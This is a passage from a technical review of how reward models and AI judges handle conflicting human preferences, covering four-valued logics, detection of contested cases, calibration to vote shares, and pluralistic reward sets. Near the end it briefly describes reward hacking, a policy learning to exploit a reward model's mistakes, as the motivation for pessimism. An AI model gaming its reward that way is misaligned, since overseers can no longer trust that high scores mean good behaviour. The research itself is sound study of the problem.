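| SimpleQA | Smaller | 0.624 | 0.570 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The average gain was 0.062, but the two-question method gave no verdict on about 46% of the claims, while the single-question method judged them all. Skipping hard questions usually raises a judge's accuracy, so a fairer comparison would let the single-question judge skip the same number of its least confident answers. The two-question method also used about twice as many tokens and took nearly three times as long.

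The rates of "both" and "neither" depended heavily on the model. In one comparison on the same SimpleQA claims, GPT models returned "both" for 59% of claims and "neither" for 0.1%, while Claude models returned "both" for 20% and "neither" for 30%.

"Both" also didn't mean that people disagreed, since every question had a known answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model returned "neither" for the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because views differ on who discovered it. Allen and colleagues interpret this as incomplete knowledge, but it is closer to conflict.

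They also connected a language model to a program that reasons about the safety of medicines, with 228 stated facts and 712 inferred ones. The system found 92 contradictions. In one, the program inferred that an opioid isn't addictive, and the language model refuted it. In classical logic, one contradiction implies every claim, so the program's conclusions would have been worthless. Belnap's logic blocks that step, so the program could keep reasoning about other medicines. The contradictions pointed to medical errors that someone should correct, but a conflict of values between annotators may have no such correction.

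### Neutrosophic proposals

Neutrosophic logic, which Florentin Smarandache introduced in the 1990s, adds a third number for indeterminacy and lets all three vary freely between 0 and 1. In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) asked four older GPT models to rate the truth, indeterminacy and falsity of five statements, one for each kind of uncertainty. Each model rated each statement five times.

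The three numbers added up to more than 1 in 66% of the ratings. The share was 95% for a statement that lying to save an innocent life is both right and wrong. The researchers treat 50% as the rate for random ratings, but three random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1 about 83% of the time. They also told the models in the prompt that the numbers didn't have to add up to 1, and they acknowledge that the results partly reflect compliance with the prompt.

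Truth plus falsity is a more direct measure of conflict, and the paper's averages give mixed results:

| Statement | Truth | Indeterminacy | Falsity | Truth plus falsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to save a life is right and wrong | 0.605 | 0.530 | 0.470 | 1.075 |
| The number of stars is even | 0.160 | 0.865 | 0.280 | 0.440 |
| This sentence is false | 0.120 | 0.865 | 0.370 | 0.490 |

The ethical statement got clearly different ratings from the unknown fact about the stars. But the last statement, a standard example of a contradiction, got almost the same ratings as the unknown fact. With only one statement of each kind, we can't tell whether either result would hold for other statements.

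In *(T, I, N, F) Neutrosophic Weak and Strong Paraconsistency* (Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez, 2026), the same researchers propose using these ratings as rewards. Each principle would rate a response, and the combined reward would keep the highest truth, the average indeterminacy and the highest falsity. In the example of the former colleague's email address, the response that explains how to find it might get (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) from helpfulness and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) from harmlessness. The combined reward is (0.9, 0.1, 0.9), which still shows the conflict. But as with keeping everything in a bilattice, one extreme rating out of fifty would show as much conflict as an even split.

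Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez say that the evidence for the value of such a reward head is preliminary, and that nobody has yet checked the ratings against panels of diverse human annotators. They also report that the share of responses whose truth and falsity summed to more than 1 varied about threefold across three judge models.

### A reward model with separate support and opposition

No published reward model appears to have been trained to output a support–opposition pair. The following hypothetical design combines the ideas above to show what such a model would need.

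1. Annotators answer two questions about each response: "Is there a good reason to give it?" and "Is there a good reason not to?" The developer stores each person's two answers together.
2. The reward model's head gives probabilities for the four combinations of answers: $p_{\text{both}}$, $p_{\text{for}}$, $p_{\text{against}}$ and $p_{\text{neither}}$.
3. Training minimises $-\log p$ for the combination each annotator chose. With enough answers about a response, the best fit gives each combination its share of annotators.
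4. The pair is $s = p_{\text{both}} + p_{\text{for}}$ and $o = p_{\text{both}} + p_{\text{against}}$.

Suppose 40 of 100 annotators see good reasons on both sides of telling the friend, 30 see only reasons for it, 25 see only reasons against it and 5 see neither. In total, 70 see reasons for it and 65 see reasons against it, so the pair is (0.70, 0.65). The independence formula multiplies these to give 0.455 for "both", while the head can learn the true share of 0.40.

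Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache blame the loss of conflict on the rule that probabilities must add up to 1. The four probabilities here also add up to 1, but they still show the conflict because "both" is one of the outcomes.

Existing preference pairs couldn't train this head, because a model that predicted preferences from $s - o$ would make the same predictions with (0, 0) as with (0.9, 0.9). The developer would have to collect new answers, and some annotators would have to answer twice to separate lasting conflict from noise.

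The design also wouldn't measure ignorance. The five annotators who chose "neither" read the response and found no strong reasons, which is closer to indifference. The loss doesn't train the head to predict "neither" for responses unlike anything in the training data, so the head might confidently predict "both". The design would still need an ensemble or some other estimate of ignorance.

### Are "both" and "neither" truth values?

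Didier Dubois objected in *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* (2008) that Belnap's logic confuses truth values with states of information. For example, a medicine is either safe for children or not, while "unknown" and "contradictory" describe what somebody has heard about its safety. *Degrees of truth, Ill-Known sets and contradiction* also argues against calculating the status of a compound claim from the statuses of its parts, as Belnap's tables do.

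This second objection matters for annotators. Suppose one annotator calls a response helpful and safe, and another calls it unhelpful and unsafe. "Helpful" and "unsafe" each get the value "both". Belnap's table for "and" then gives "both" for "helpful but unsafe", although each annotator would deny it. Ciucci and Dubois give an abstract example with the same structure. Their alternative keeps each source's reports and evaluates every compound claim from them, so "helpful but unsafe" is rejected.

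The tables can also hide a conflict. If reports disagree about whether a response is kind and there are none about whether it is accurate, "kind and accurate" gets (0, 1), or plain "false". *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), a recent use of the four values in decision analysis, describes this as resolving the two kinds of ambiguity pessimistically. This has some logic, since someone denied that the response was kind and nobody confirmed that it was both kind and accurate. But a developer who saw only the result would think the matter was settled.

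*Generalized truth values* (Wansing and Belnap, 2010) is a direct reply to Dubois. In a later paper, *Remarks on Semantic Information and Logic*, Wansing describes Belnap's four values as "told values", which record what someone has been told about a claim, not whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* (2010) also lists conveying information about a claim as one use of truth values.

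The "told" reading largely answers the first objection, because it treats the values as states of information. It doesn't fix the calculation for "helpful but unsafe", which combines one annotator's praise with the other's criticism. A developer can avoid the problem by storing pairs only for questions that annotators answered, and by asking about important combinations directly.

### Why two orders give no single ranking

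The truth order can rank only some pairs of responses. It puts (0.7, 0.1) above (0.5, 0.3), because the first has more support and less opposition. But it can't rank (0.9, 0.9) against (0, 0), because the first has more of both. If support and opposition were independent random numbers, the truth order would be unable to rank half of all pairs. The information order puts (0.9, 0.9) above (0, 0), but only because there is more information about it, which doesn't make it a better response.

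To get one number for policy training, a developer could use

$$r = s - \lambda o$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much opposition counts against support. With $\lambda = 1$, the contested response and the unknown one tie at 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the contested response scores 0.45 and wins. With $\lambda = 2$, it scores −0.9 and loses. The bilattice doesn't determine $\lambda$, so the developer has to decide how much weight an objection deserves.

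## How well do these models find contested cases?

Conflict scores help a developer find contested cases only if those cases score higher than the rest. Researchers usually test this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen contested case above a randomly chosen agreed one. If a detector gives three contested cases scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two agreed cases scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the contested case scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons. The AUROC is therefore 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

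### The baseline on human preferences

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested reward models built on Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024. They held back about 500 pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and recorded the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher, which can't fall below 0.5.

| How annotators judged the pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
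|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave slightly more decisive probabilities for diverging pairs than for agreed ones. Training on every vote lowered all the probabilities but hardly separated the two groups.

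With enough votes, an evenly split pair would get a margin near zero, but the model is trained on only a few votes per pair and has to generalise from similar pairs. The margins did shrink for ties, so they may mostly reflect how different the two responses are. An answer and a refusal are very different, and they are also the kind of pair that divides people.

A small margin is a poor sign of conflict. Its AUROC on MultiPref was 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with every vote. The corresponding scores on HelpSteer2 were 0.482 and 0.489. All four are slightly worse than guessing, which would score 0.5.

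The original mean-and-variance model from 2023 did a little better, with 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2, but it picked the preferred response only 53% and 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues changed its training so that it also learned from the strength of each preference. A score difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training then matches the predicted share of each label to the annotators' votes. To rank pairs, they calculated

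$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

where a lower value means a more contested pair, and they tuned $\lambda$ on separate data. The AUROC rose to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and the model was as accurate as an ordinary one.

On HelpSteer2, a third model learned to predict the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5. Its measure of divisiveness was the joint probability of the two extreme scores. This five-class model reached 0.648, the best result in the study.

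This performance is still weak for practical use. If the scores of contested and agreed pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the contested pairs also flags about 30% of the agreed ones. In a dataset where 15% of pairs are contested, only about 23% of the flagged pairs would be contested. The test sets are also small, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The best results are clearly above chance, but the ranking of the distributional models is less certain.

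Noisy labels may explain part of the weakness. If half of the pairs marked as diverging were really agreed pairs on which an annotator made a mistake, a perfect detector of real disagreement would reach only 0.75, because it could do no better than chance on those pairs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the reliability of individual annotators in the same datasets, and the averages are only 0.646 for MultiPref and 0.617 for HelpSteer2. But annotators who consistently hold a minority view can also get low estimates, so these figures don't show how much of the disagreement is noise.

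### Later results on the same data

Later reward models haven't clearly improved on this baseline, partly because researchers rarely test how well the models detect contested cases. Fang and colleagues trained on both datasets but focused on accuracy and calibration.

Wang and colleagues came closer with their diffusion model. They give no AUROC, but one follows if an output with several peaks counts as a sign of conflict. This test flags 55.5% of responses with widely spread helpfulness ratings and 37.6% of those with close ratings, so its AUROC is

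$$\frac{1 + 0.555 - 0.376}{2} = 0.59$$

The same calculation gives 0.63 when comparing responses that received both low and high ratings with those whose ratings were close. These figures are for single responses rather than pairs, so they are only roughly comparable with 0.648. A graded score from the same model might do better.

The diffusion model's predictions vary usefully between responses. For helpfulness, they were closer to the human ratings than a single overall distribution applied to every response (a distance of 0.80 versus 1.03 on a five-level scale), but for correctness, the single distribution was better on two of three measures.

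### AI judges and divisive prompts

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and these have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues had one compare the response pairs in MultiPref, with the option of declaring a tie. It picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it did so in 57.3% and 64.6% of pairs, respectively.

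The judge also tended to favour answering over refusing or asking for clarification. When annotators were divided over whether a chatbot should answer or refuse, the judge preferred the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For vague prompts, it gave responses that covered several readings an average of 8.5 out of 10, and those that asked the user to clarify 6.9. A benchmark that uses such a judge penalises developers who design their models to refuse or ask for clarification in contested cases.

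Zhang and colleagues used their five-class model to look for contested prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They scored the divisiveness of five leading models' responses to each prompt, averaged the scores, and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 were underspecified. WildBench's judge preferred the complying response in all 21. In six of the underspecified cases, a model asked for clarification, and the response that asked lost in five of those six.

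This is a sensible use for a weak detector, because a person checks the results and needs only a list with a higher share of contested prompts than a random sample. The study didn't include a random sample of 50 for comparison. But choices between complying and refusing caused only about 5% of the disagreements in the training datasets, so 42% suggests that the detector did better than random selection would have.

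### Letting a judge answer "conflicting"

A judge might choose sides less often if it had an explicit alternative. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this on fact-checking, where a judge reads a claim with evidence and answers "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

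The main dataset has 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence gathered by people. Of these, 150 are labeled as having conflicting evidence and 35 as lacking evidence. The second dataset, VitaminC-Mixed, has 250 claims. Its conflicts are artificial, each made by joining a supporting and a refuting passage from different versions of a Wikipedia page. The table shows how often four judges answered "supports" or "refutes" when the label was conflicting or lacking evidence.

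| Judge | AVeriTeC, conflicting | AVeriTeC, too little evidence | VitaminC-Mixed, conflicting | VitaminC-Mixed, too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 9% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 29% | 24% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 20% | 36% | 48% |

The earlier prompt pushed the judges towards "conflicting" by including a detailed definition, three worked examples and an instruction not to reduce mixed evidence to a refutation. When the prompt described the four answers neutrally, the judges chose a side on 59–64% of AVeriTeC's conflicting claims.

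The judges could often recognise the conflict. Xu asked them separately whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, they found both only 8% and 12% of the time. The other two judges failed a validity check on this test. For the first two, at least, asking directly about the evidence detects conflict better than relying on a final verdict.

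Majority voting can remove the warning given when one judge declines to choose a side. The panel of three older models chose a side on 28 of AVeriTeC's 150 conflicting claims. All three votes were usable on 27 of these. The judges were unanimous on 14, and on the other 13 two judges outvoted one who had declined to choose a side.

Xu then changed the rule so that one vote for "conflicting" was enough to stop the panel from choosing a side. The panel labelled 89% of conflicting claims correctly, up from 77%, but its accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%. This trade-off looks good on this sample because more than half of the claims are conflicting. If only 100 of 1,000 claims were conflicting and the rest were one-sided, a panel with the same rates would find 12 more conflicts but judge about 100 fewer one-sided claims correctly.

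Raising the confidence required for a verdict would not help much, because the panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly chose a side and 0.93 when it chose one correctly. Xu also had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the panel's three models, separately split each claim into parts and note whether the evidence on each part was mixed. Using confidence to find conflicting claims among the individual judges' one-sided verdicts gave an AUROC of 0.694. Using features from this record gave 0.718, and using both gave 0.780.

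### What AI judges disagree about

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why judges disagree. They asked 21 language models to choose the better response in about 50,000 pairs and to compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They asked about each attribute twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and kept only the answers that stayed the same.

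One pair consisted of two home workouts, A and B. Eight judges preferred A and eleven preferred B, but all nineteen found B more specific, and all eighteen who gave a consistent answer found A more insightful. The judges apparently differed in how much weight they gave each attribute.

Cao and colleagues found that judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, after excluding two small models that usually favoured whichever response was in a particular position. In a small human study, seven people agreed on 57.6% of winners and 92.8% of attributes, though the researchers had picked 21 cases that divided the models.

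Using all 21 models, Cao and colleagues also compared pairs of judges that had at least 20 consistent attribute judgements in common. Paired judges chose different winners in 21.8% of cases where they disagreed about at least one attribute, and in 14.5% of cases where they agreed about all of them. Differences in attribute judgements therefore explain only part of the disagreement about winners.

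Different priorities among judges could explain much of the rest. Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. When they split a judge's data in half, the two halves produced similar weights, but the weights differed between judges. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more to empathy than to correctness.

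Some of the 14.5% could also be noise, because each judge chose an overall winner only once, with the responses in one order. Excluding the two small models reduces the figure to about 12%. The high agreement on attributes also depends on the consistency filter. With a single answer per attribute, judges agreed on 76.5% of attributes and 76.7% of winners.

### Conflict or difficulty?

These studies use different stand-ins for conflict. Zhang and colleagues count a pair as contested if a few people disagreed on it once. Cao and colleagues study disagreement between language models, which may not match disagreement between people. Xu relies on the datasets' labels. In a small check of those labels, two reviewers read the same 20 AVeriTeC claims. One marked three as conflicts that should be preserved and the other marked two, with none in common. Xu didn't complete the full review.

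None of the three studies asked people the same question again after a delay, so none can separate lasting conflict from mistakes on difficult items. A hard mathematics problem can divide annotators as a moral question does, even though only one side is right. Some disagreements in *JudgeProfile* look like mistakes of this kind. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 66% of the time on which had the more correct final answer.

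The diffusion model's distributions also respond to difficulty. When Wang and colleagues used them to discard the least certain 30% of decisions, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 50.8% to 57.0%. Those problems have known answers, so the uncertainty can't come only from conflicting values.

Other evidence suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared expert and crowd annotators on part of MultiPref and found that the two groups' majorities preferred opposite responses in one in eleven comparisons. If these disagreements arose because similar responses are hard to tell apart, they should be rarer when one response comes from a much better model. On a broader measure, the two groups diverged in 48% of comparisons between the most closely matched models and 51% between the most widely separated. This test is indirect, since a much better model can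 still give a similar answer to a particular prompt.

A stricter test would mix moral questions, on which people keep giving the same opposed answers, with hard factual questions that many people get wrong. A model that detects conflict should give high scores only to the moral questions, while one that detects difficulty would also give high scores to the factual ones.

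## What does calibration mean when people disagree?

A detector of contested cases only has to rank them above agreed ones. Calibration is stricter, because it concerns the numbers themselves: among all the cases where a model gives a probability of 0.6, the event should happen 60% of the time. When people disagree, that event can be several different things. Suppose the public splits 60–40 in favour of response A over response B. A model could aim at any of three targets:

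- The chance that the majority label is correct. This only makes sense if there is a fact to get right, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe. If the majority is right about 900 of 1,000 factual questions with a 60–40 split, the calibrated confidence in A is 0.9.
- The share of people who prefer A. This is 0.6, whether or not they are right.
- The reliability of the estimate of that share. Six votes out of ten give a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.83, and 600 out of 1,000 give one from 0.57 to 0.63. Such intervals are calibrated if 95% of them contain the true share.

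A model output of 0.9 is right for correctness but 0.3 too high for the share, while an output of 0.6 is right for the share but too low for correctness. If the model also gives a range of 0.59 to 0.61 for the share after ten votes, the range is centered on the right value but far too narrow for so few votes.

An option's vote share matches its chance of being correct only by luck. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) states that the two match if, among questions where 60% vote for the leading option, that option is correct 60% of the time. Questions of value may have no correct answer, so developers often use a panel's majority verdict instead. Larger panels exaggerate the majority more. If the public favours A over B by 60% to 40%, a panel of 101 people drawn from it favours A 98% of the time.

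### Calibrating to the majority verdict

Expected calibration error, the usual measure, groups predictions by their stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this error both against majority labels and against labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes. They used simulated data in which annotators split 70–30 on one cluster of items, and corrected a classifier by temperature scaling, which divides all its scores by the same number.

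Choosing that number to fit the majority labels cut the error against the majority from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the error against individual votes from 6.3% to 9.6%. The majority label in the divided cluster was always the same, so the correction pushed the classifier's confidence there towards 1 when it should have been 0.7.

The same problem appeared with real votes. In ChaosNLI, for each of 3,113 examples, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The language model RoBERTa-Large had an error against individual votes of 27.8% before any correction and 10.6% after temperature scaling on majority labels. Scaling on the full distribution of votes reduced the error to 3.2%. Scaling on one randomly chosen vote per example worked just as well (2.8%), because the chance of drawing each answer equals its share of the votes.

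A model can have a low average error without distinguishing contested items from uncontested ones. If half of all pairs split 100–0 and half split 60–40, a model that predicts 0.8 for every pair has no calibration error, yet it is wrong by 0.2 on each one. Tao and colleagues also tested a correction that used only majority labels and the model's average confidence, and it still reduced the error to 4.2%.

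Rescaling can't add information about individual items that the model never learned. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared a rescaled cyberbullying classifier with one trained on the distribution of five annotators' labels. When the annotators split, the rescaled classifier put most of its probability on one label, while the classifier trained on the distribution divided its probability roughly as the annotators had divided their votes.

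Calibration tests for reward models often cover only correctness. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured how well reward models' probabilities predicted which one of four responses was correct on the RewardBench2 benchmark. It left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, which doesn't fit a test with a single correct response.

### Matching the vote on every pair

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a stricter standard for the share of people. They replace the single reward function with a small set of them, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the share of annotators who do:

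$$\hat{p}(A, B) = \sum_j \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)] = p^*(A, B)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight of function $r_j$, the bracket is 1 if the function ranks A higher and 0 otherwise, and $p^*$ is the true share.

This example returns to the user whose friend's partner is cheating, and its numbers are invented. Response A advises telling the friend, B advises staying out of it, and C advises urging the partner to confess.

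| Reward function | Weight | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Functions 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so the set predicts that $0.45 + 0.15 = 60\%$ of people do. It also predicts that 45% prefer A to C and 40% prefer B to C. If annotators vote in these proportions, the set is perfectly calibrated. No Bradley–Terry model can match all three, because one that gives C 55% against A and 60% against B must give A only 55% against B.

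The match doesn't prove that the set describes the public correctly. Suppose instead that 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, another 40% C, B, A, 15% C, A, B, and 5% A, C, B. All three shares stay the same, but nobody in this public ranks B first, whereas 40% do in the table. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes can't determine how people would choose among more than two responses, and they don't claim to recover the real groups.

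### How many reward functions are enough?

A set with one function per annotator would be perfectly calibrated but far too large to use. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close. For any $\varepsilon$, some set of about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ functions has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$.

The proof works by choosing $k$ annotators at random and giving their reward functions equal weight. If a share $p$ of the public prefers A, the expected squared error of the sample's share is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. So 25 functions are enough to keep the typical error within 10 percentage points, and 100 are enough to keep it within 5, however many annotators or prompts there are.

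This shows that a good set exists, but a developer can't build it this way because nobody observes the annotators' full reward functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that even for a single prompt with every pairwise share known, no algorithm can always find a perfect set in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Another theorem concerns outliers, meaning functions that disagree with the public far more often than necessary. For any $\beta \geq 2$, functions whose rate of disagreement exceeds $\beta$ times the lowest possible rate, plus $(\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, have a total weight of at most $1/(\beta-1)$. The theorem also shows that removing outliers worsens calibration by at most a limited amount.

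On divided data, this guarantee rules out almost nothing. The average majority in MultiPref is 63%, so even a function that always picks the majority preference disagrees with 37% of votes. With $\beta = 3$, a function would have to disagree with more than 111% of votes to count as an outlier, which is impossible.

### Learning a set from real votes

To train a set of reward models, Halpern and colleagues first fit one to the vote shares instead of majority labels. They then train a second model on the differences between the first model's predictions and the shares, and readjust the weights. Each further model corrects the errors left by the earlier ones.

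They trained sets of up to eight models, all based on Llama 3 8B, on four datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM (votes from AI reward models) | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

Sets of two to four models beat the best possible single function on prompts held back from training in all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

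However, the "single function" in this comparison has to give all its weight to one response in each pair. On a 60–40 pair, its squared error is at least $0.4^2 = 0.16$, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 0.6. Even a model that always predicted 0.5 would have a lower error than the single function on every pair with a majority below 75%. The experiment therefore shows that several all-or-nothing functions match the votes better than one does, but not that they improve on an ordinary reward model trained on vote shares.

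The models in each set ranked responses differently. On MultiPref, the rank correlations between them ranged from −0.33 to 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. This variety could come from different viewpoints or from fitting later models to chance errors in small panels. Halpern and colleagues prove that this sampling error adds a constant to the measured loss, so even a perfect set of models would not have zero loss.

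### What a matched share leaves out

Pairwise calibration assumes that every annotator has a fixed preference. If annotators split evenly only because of noise, two opposed reward functions with equal weights still match the vote perfectly, and the set of functions represents the noise as two groups of annotators who disagree.

It also doesn't measure how uncertain its prediction is. After a 2–2 vote, a set that predicts 0.5 fits the data exactly, although the true share could easily be anywhere from 15% to 85%. A developer would need to estimate reliability separately, for example by training several sets on different samples of annotators, or by predicting a distribution over the share, as Hong and colleagues' Beta reward model does. To test the intervals these methods produce, one could train on four of ChaosNLI's hundred votes per example and check how often the intervals contain the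 share among the other 96.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, try to distinguish disagreement between camps from indecision within each person. In their example, a Van Gogh painting either leaves half of viewers content and half sad, or leaves every viewer undecided between the two. They train a language model to list the beliefs people might hold about a question, estimate how common each one is, and predict how its holders would answer. When a person answers, Bayes' rule assigns most of the credit to the beliefs that best explain the answer.

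This improved the match to the full spread of answers. On OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions, the divergence between predicted and actual answers was 0.020, compared with 0.035 for the best competing method, where 0 is a perfect match. The average divergence within political parties fell from 0.043 to 0.024.

To check the beliefs themselves, Li and colleagues built a synthetic test in which each simulated person chose an object by one of four known rules, such as picking the red one. The model recovered the groups almost perfectly. But each person also had a label that matched their rule 70% of the time, and that label helped identify the groups.

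The training objective includes a small penalty for each belief, so without informative labels it would favour a single torn population over two firm camps, even if the camps were real. On real paintings, the beliefs were sometimes wrong. For one landscape, the model gave a prevalence of 37% to a belief that favours sadness, though no annotator had chosen sadness.

### Calibration by value group

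A model can be calibrated for the public as a whole and badly wrong about every group in it. If 90% of one half of the public and 30% of the other half prefer A, a prediction of 0.6 matches the overall share but is off by 0.3 for each half. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) therefore calibrate predictions for each group separately. Their model, MC-STL, adds a learned vector for the relevant group to its representation of the text. For preference pairs, it also learns a separate temperature for each group.

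They defined groups by the values at stake in HH-RLHF, and by annotators' demographics in DICES-990 (ratings of chatbot safety) and D3CODE (ratings of offensive posts). For each group, they plotted observed frequencies against predicted probabilities and fitted a line, which should have a slope of 1. The table gives the average slope, with the standard deviation across groups in brackets. It also gives "minority fit", which measures how close the predictions come to labels that the majority rejected, where higher is better.

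| Dataset | Measure | MC-STL | No groups | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Slope | 1.02 (0.05) | 0.94 (0.55) | 0.94 (0.68) |
| HH-RLHF | Minority fit | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 | Slope | 1.03 (0.03) | 0.95 (0.07) | 0.74 (0.07) |
| DICES-990 | Minority fit | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| D3CODE | Slope | 1.00 (0.15) | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.44 (0.12) |
| D3CODE | Minority fit | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

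On HH-RLHF, the ordinary models look nearly calibrated on average, but their slopes vary greatly between groups. MC-STL removes most of that variation. This is weak evidence about disagreement, because only 74 pairs in the dataset had contrasting labels. DICES-990 is better evidence because 60 people rated each conversation. On that dataset, MC-STL improved both calibration and the minority fit.

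On D3CODE the two measures moved in opposite directions. Parappan and Henao attribute this to the limited information about annotators, which made the model average over people in the same group who behave differently. Smaller groups would reduce this averaging but leave less data for each group. *PEBS* (2026) calibrates each annotator separately, because people use a 0–100 scale in different ways and a pooled model fits an average rater who matches nobody. To limit overfitting, it pulls each annotator's correction towards the overall pattern.

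### Consensus strength as a soft label

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FGD-Align*, put the degree of agreement into the training label. They convert each judgement into a range of values, with "A is slightly better" centred on 0.7 and "A is clearly better" on 0.9. They combine the annotators and criteria into one consensus strength $\mu$ between 0 and 1, and train a policy directly on the pairs with the loss

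$$-\mu \log \sigma(m) - (1-\mu)\log \sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the policy's margin in favour of A. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = \mu$, so a weak consensus produces a small margin.

The consensus strength differs from the share of votes because it depends on how strongly people prefer A or B. If 60 people find A slightly better (a score of 0.7) and 40 find B slightly better (0.3), a plain average gives $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$, although 60% prefer A. The actual method also gives the least weight to the annotators closest to the consensus and those farthest from it. With the published settings, a lone dissenter on a panel of four appears to get about 7% of the weight instead of 25%, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of preserving minority views.

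On pairs with high disagreement, Pan and colleagues score a model by how close its probabilities are to 0.5, which doesn't measure calibration against the votes. A model that predicts 0.5 for a 75–25 split scores better than one that predicts 0.75. On MultiPref, their method scored 0.921 and a version trained on majority labels scored 0.900, but the starting model had already scored 0.920.

The method matched the majority's choice on 90.0% of agreed pairs, compared with 79.5% for training on majority labels. It also separated contested from agreed pairs with an AUROC of 0.81. That is well above the 0.615 that Zhang and colleagues reached on MultiPref, but Pan and colleagues tested only pairs with high agreement or high disagreement, and even their starting model scored 0.73 on those pairs.

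## What should training do with a recorded conflict?

A reward model might learn that the public is evenly split over whether the chatbot should advise its user to tell the friend about the cheating partner. The policy still has to give some response, so recording the split only postpones the choice of how to combine people's views. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, make that choice an explicit part of the design. They developed training losses that approximate voting rules other than Borda count, such as Copeland's, so that developers don't get Borda count by default.

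Another common approach is pessimism, which lowers the reward of a response when its scores vary.

### One formula for pessimism

Researchers developed pessimism to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly and learns to produce more of them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a distribution $p$ over the rewards a response might deserve, such as the scores from an ensemble. An imaginary adversary can replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays a price for moving away from $p$. The response's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

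$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{ E_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \right\} = -\beta \log E_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

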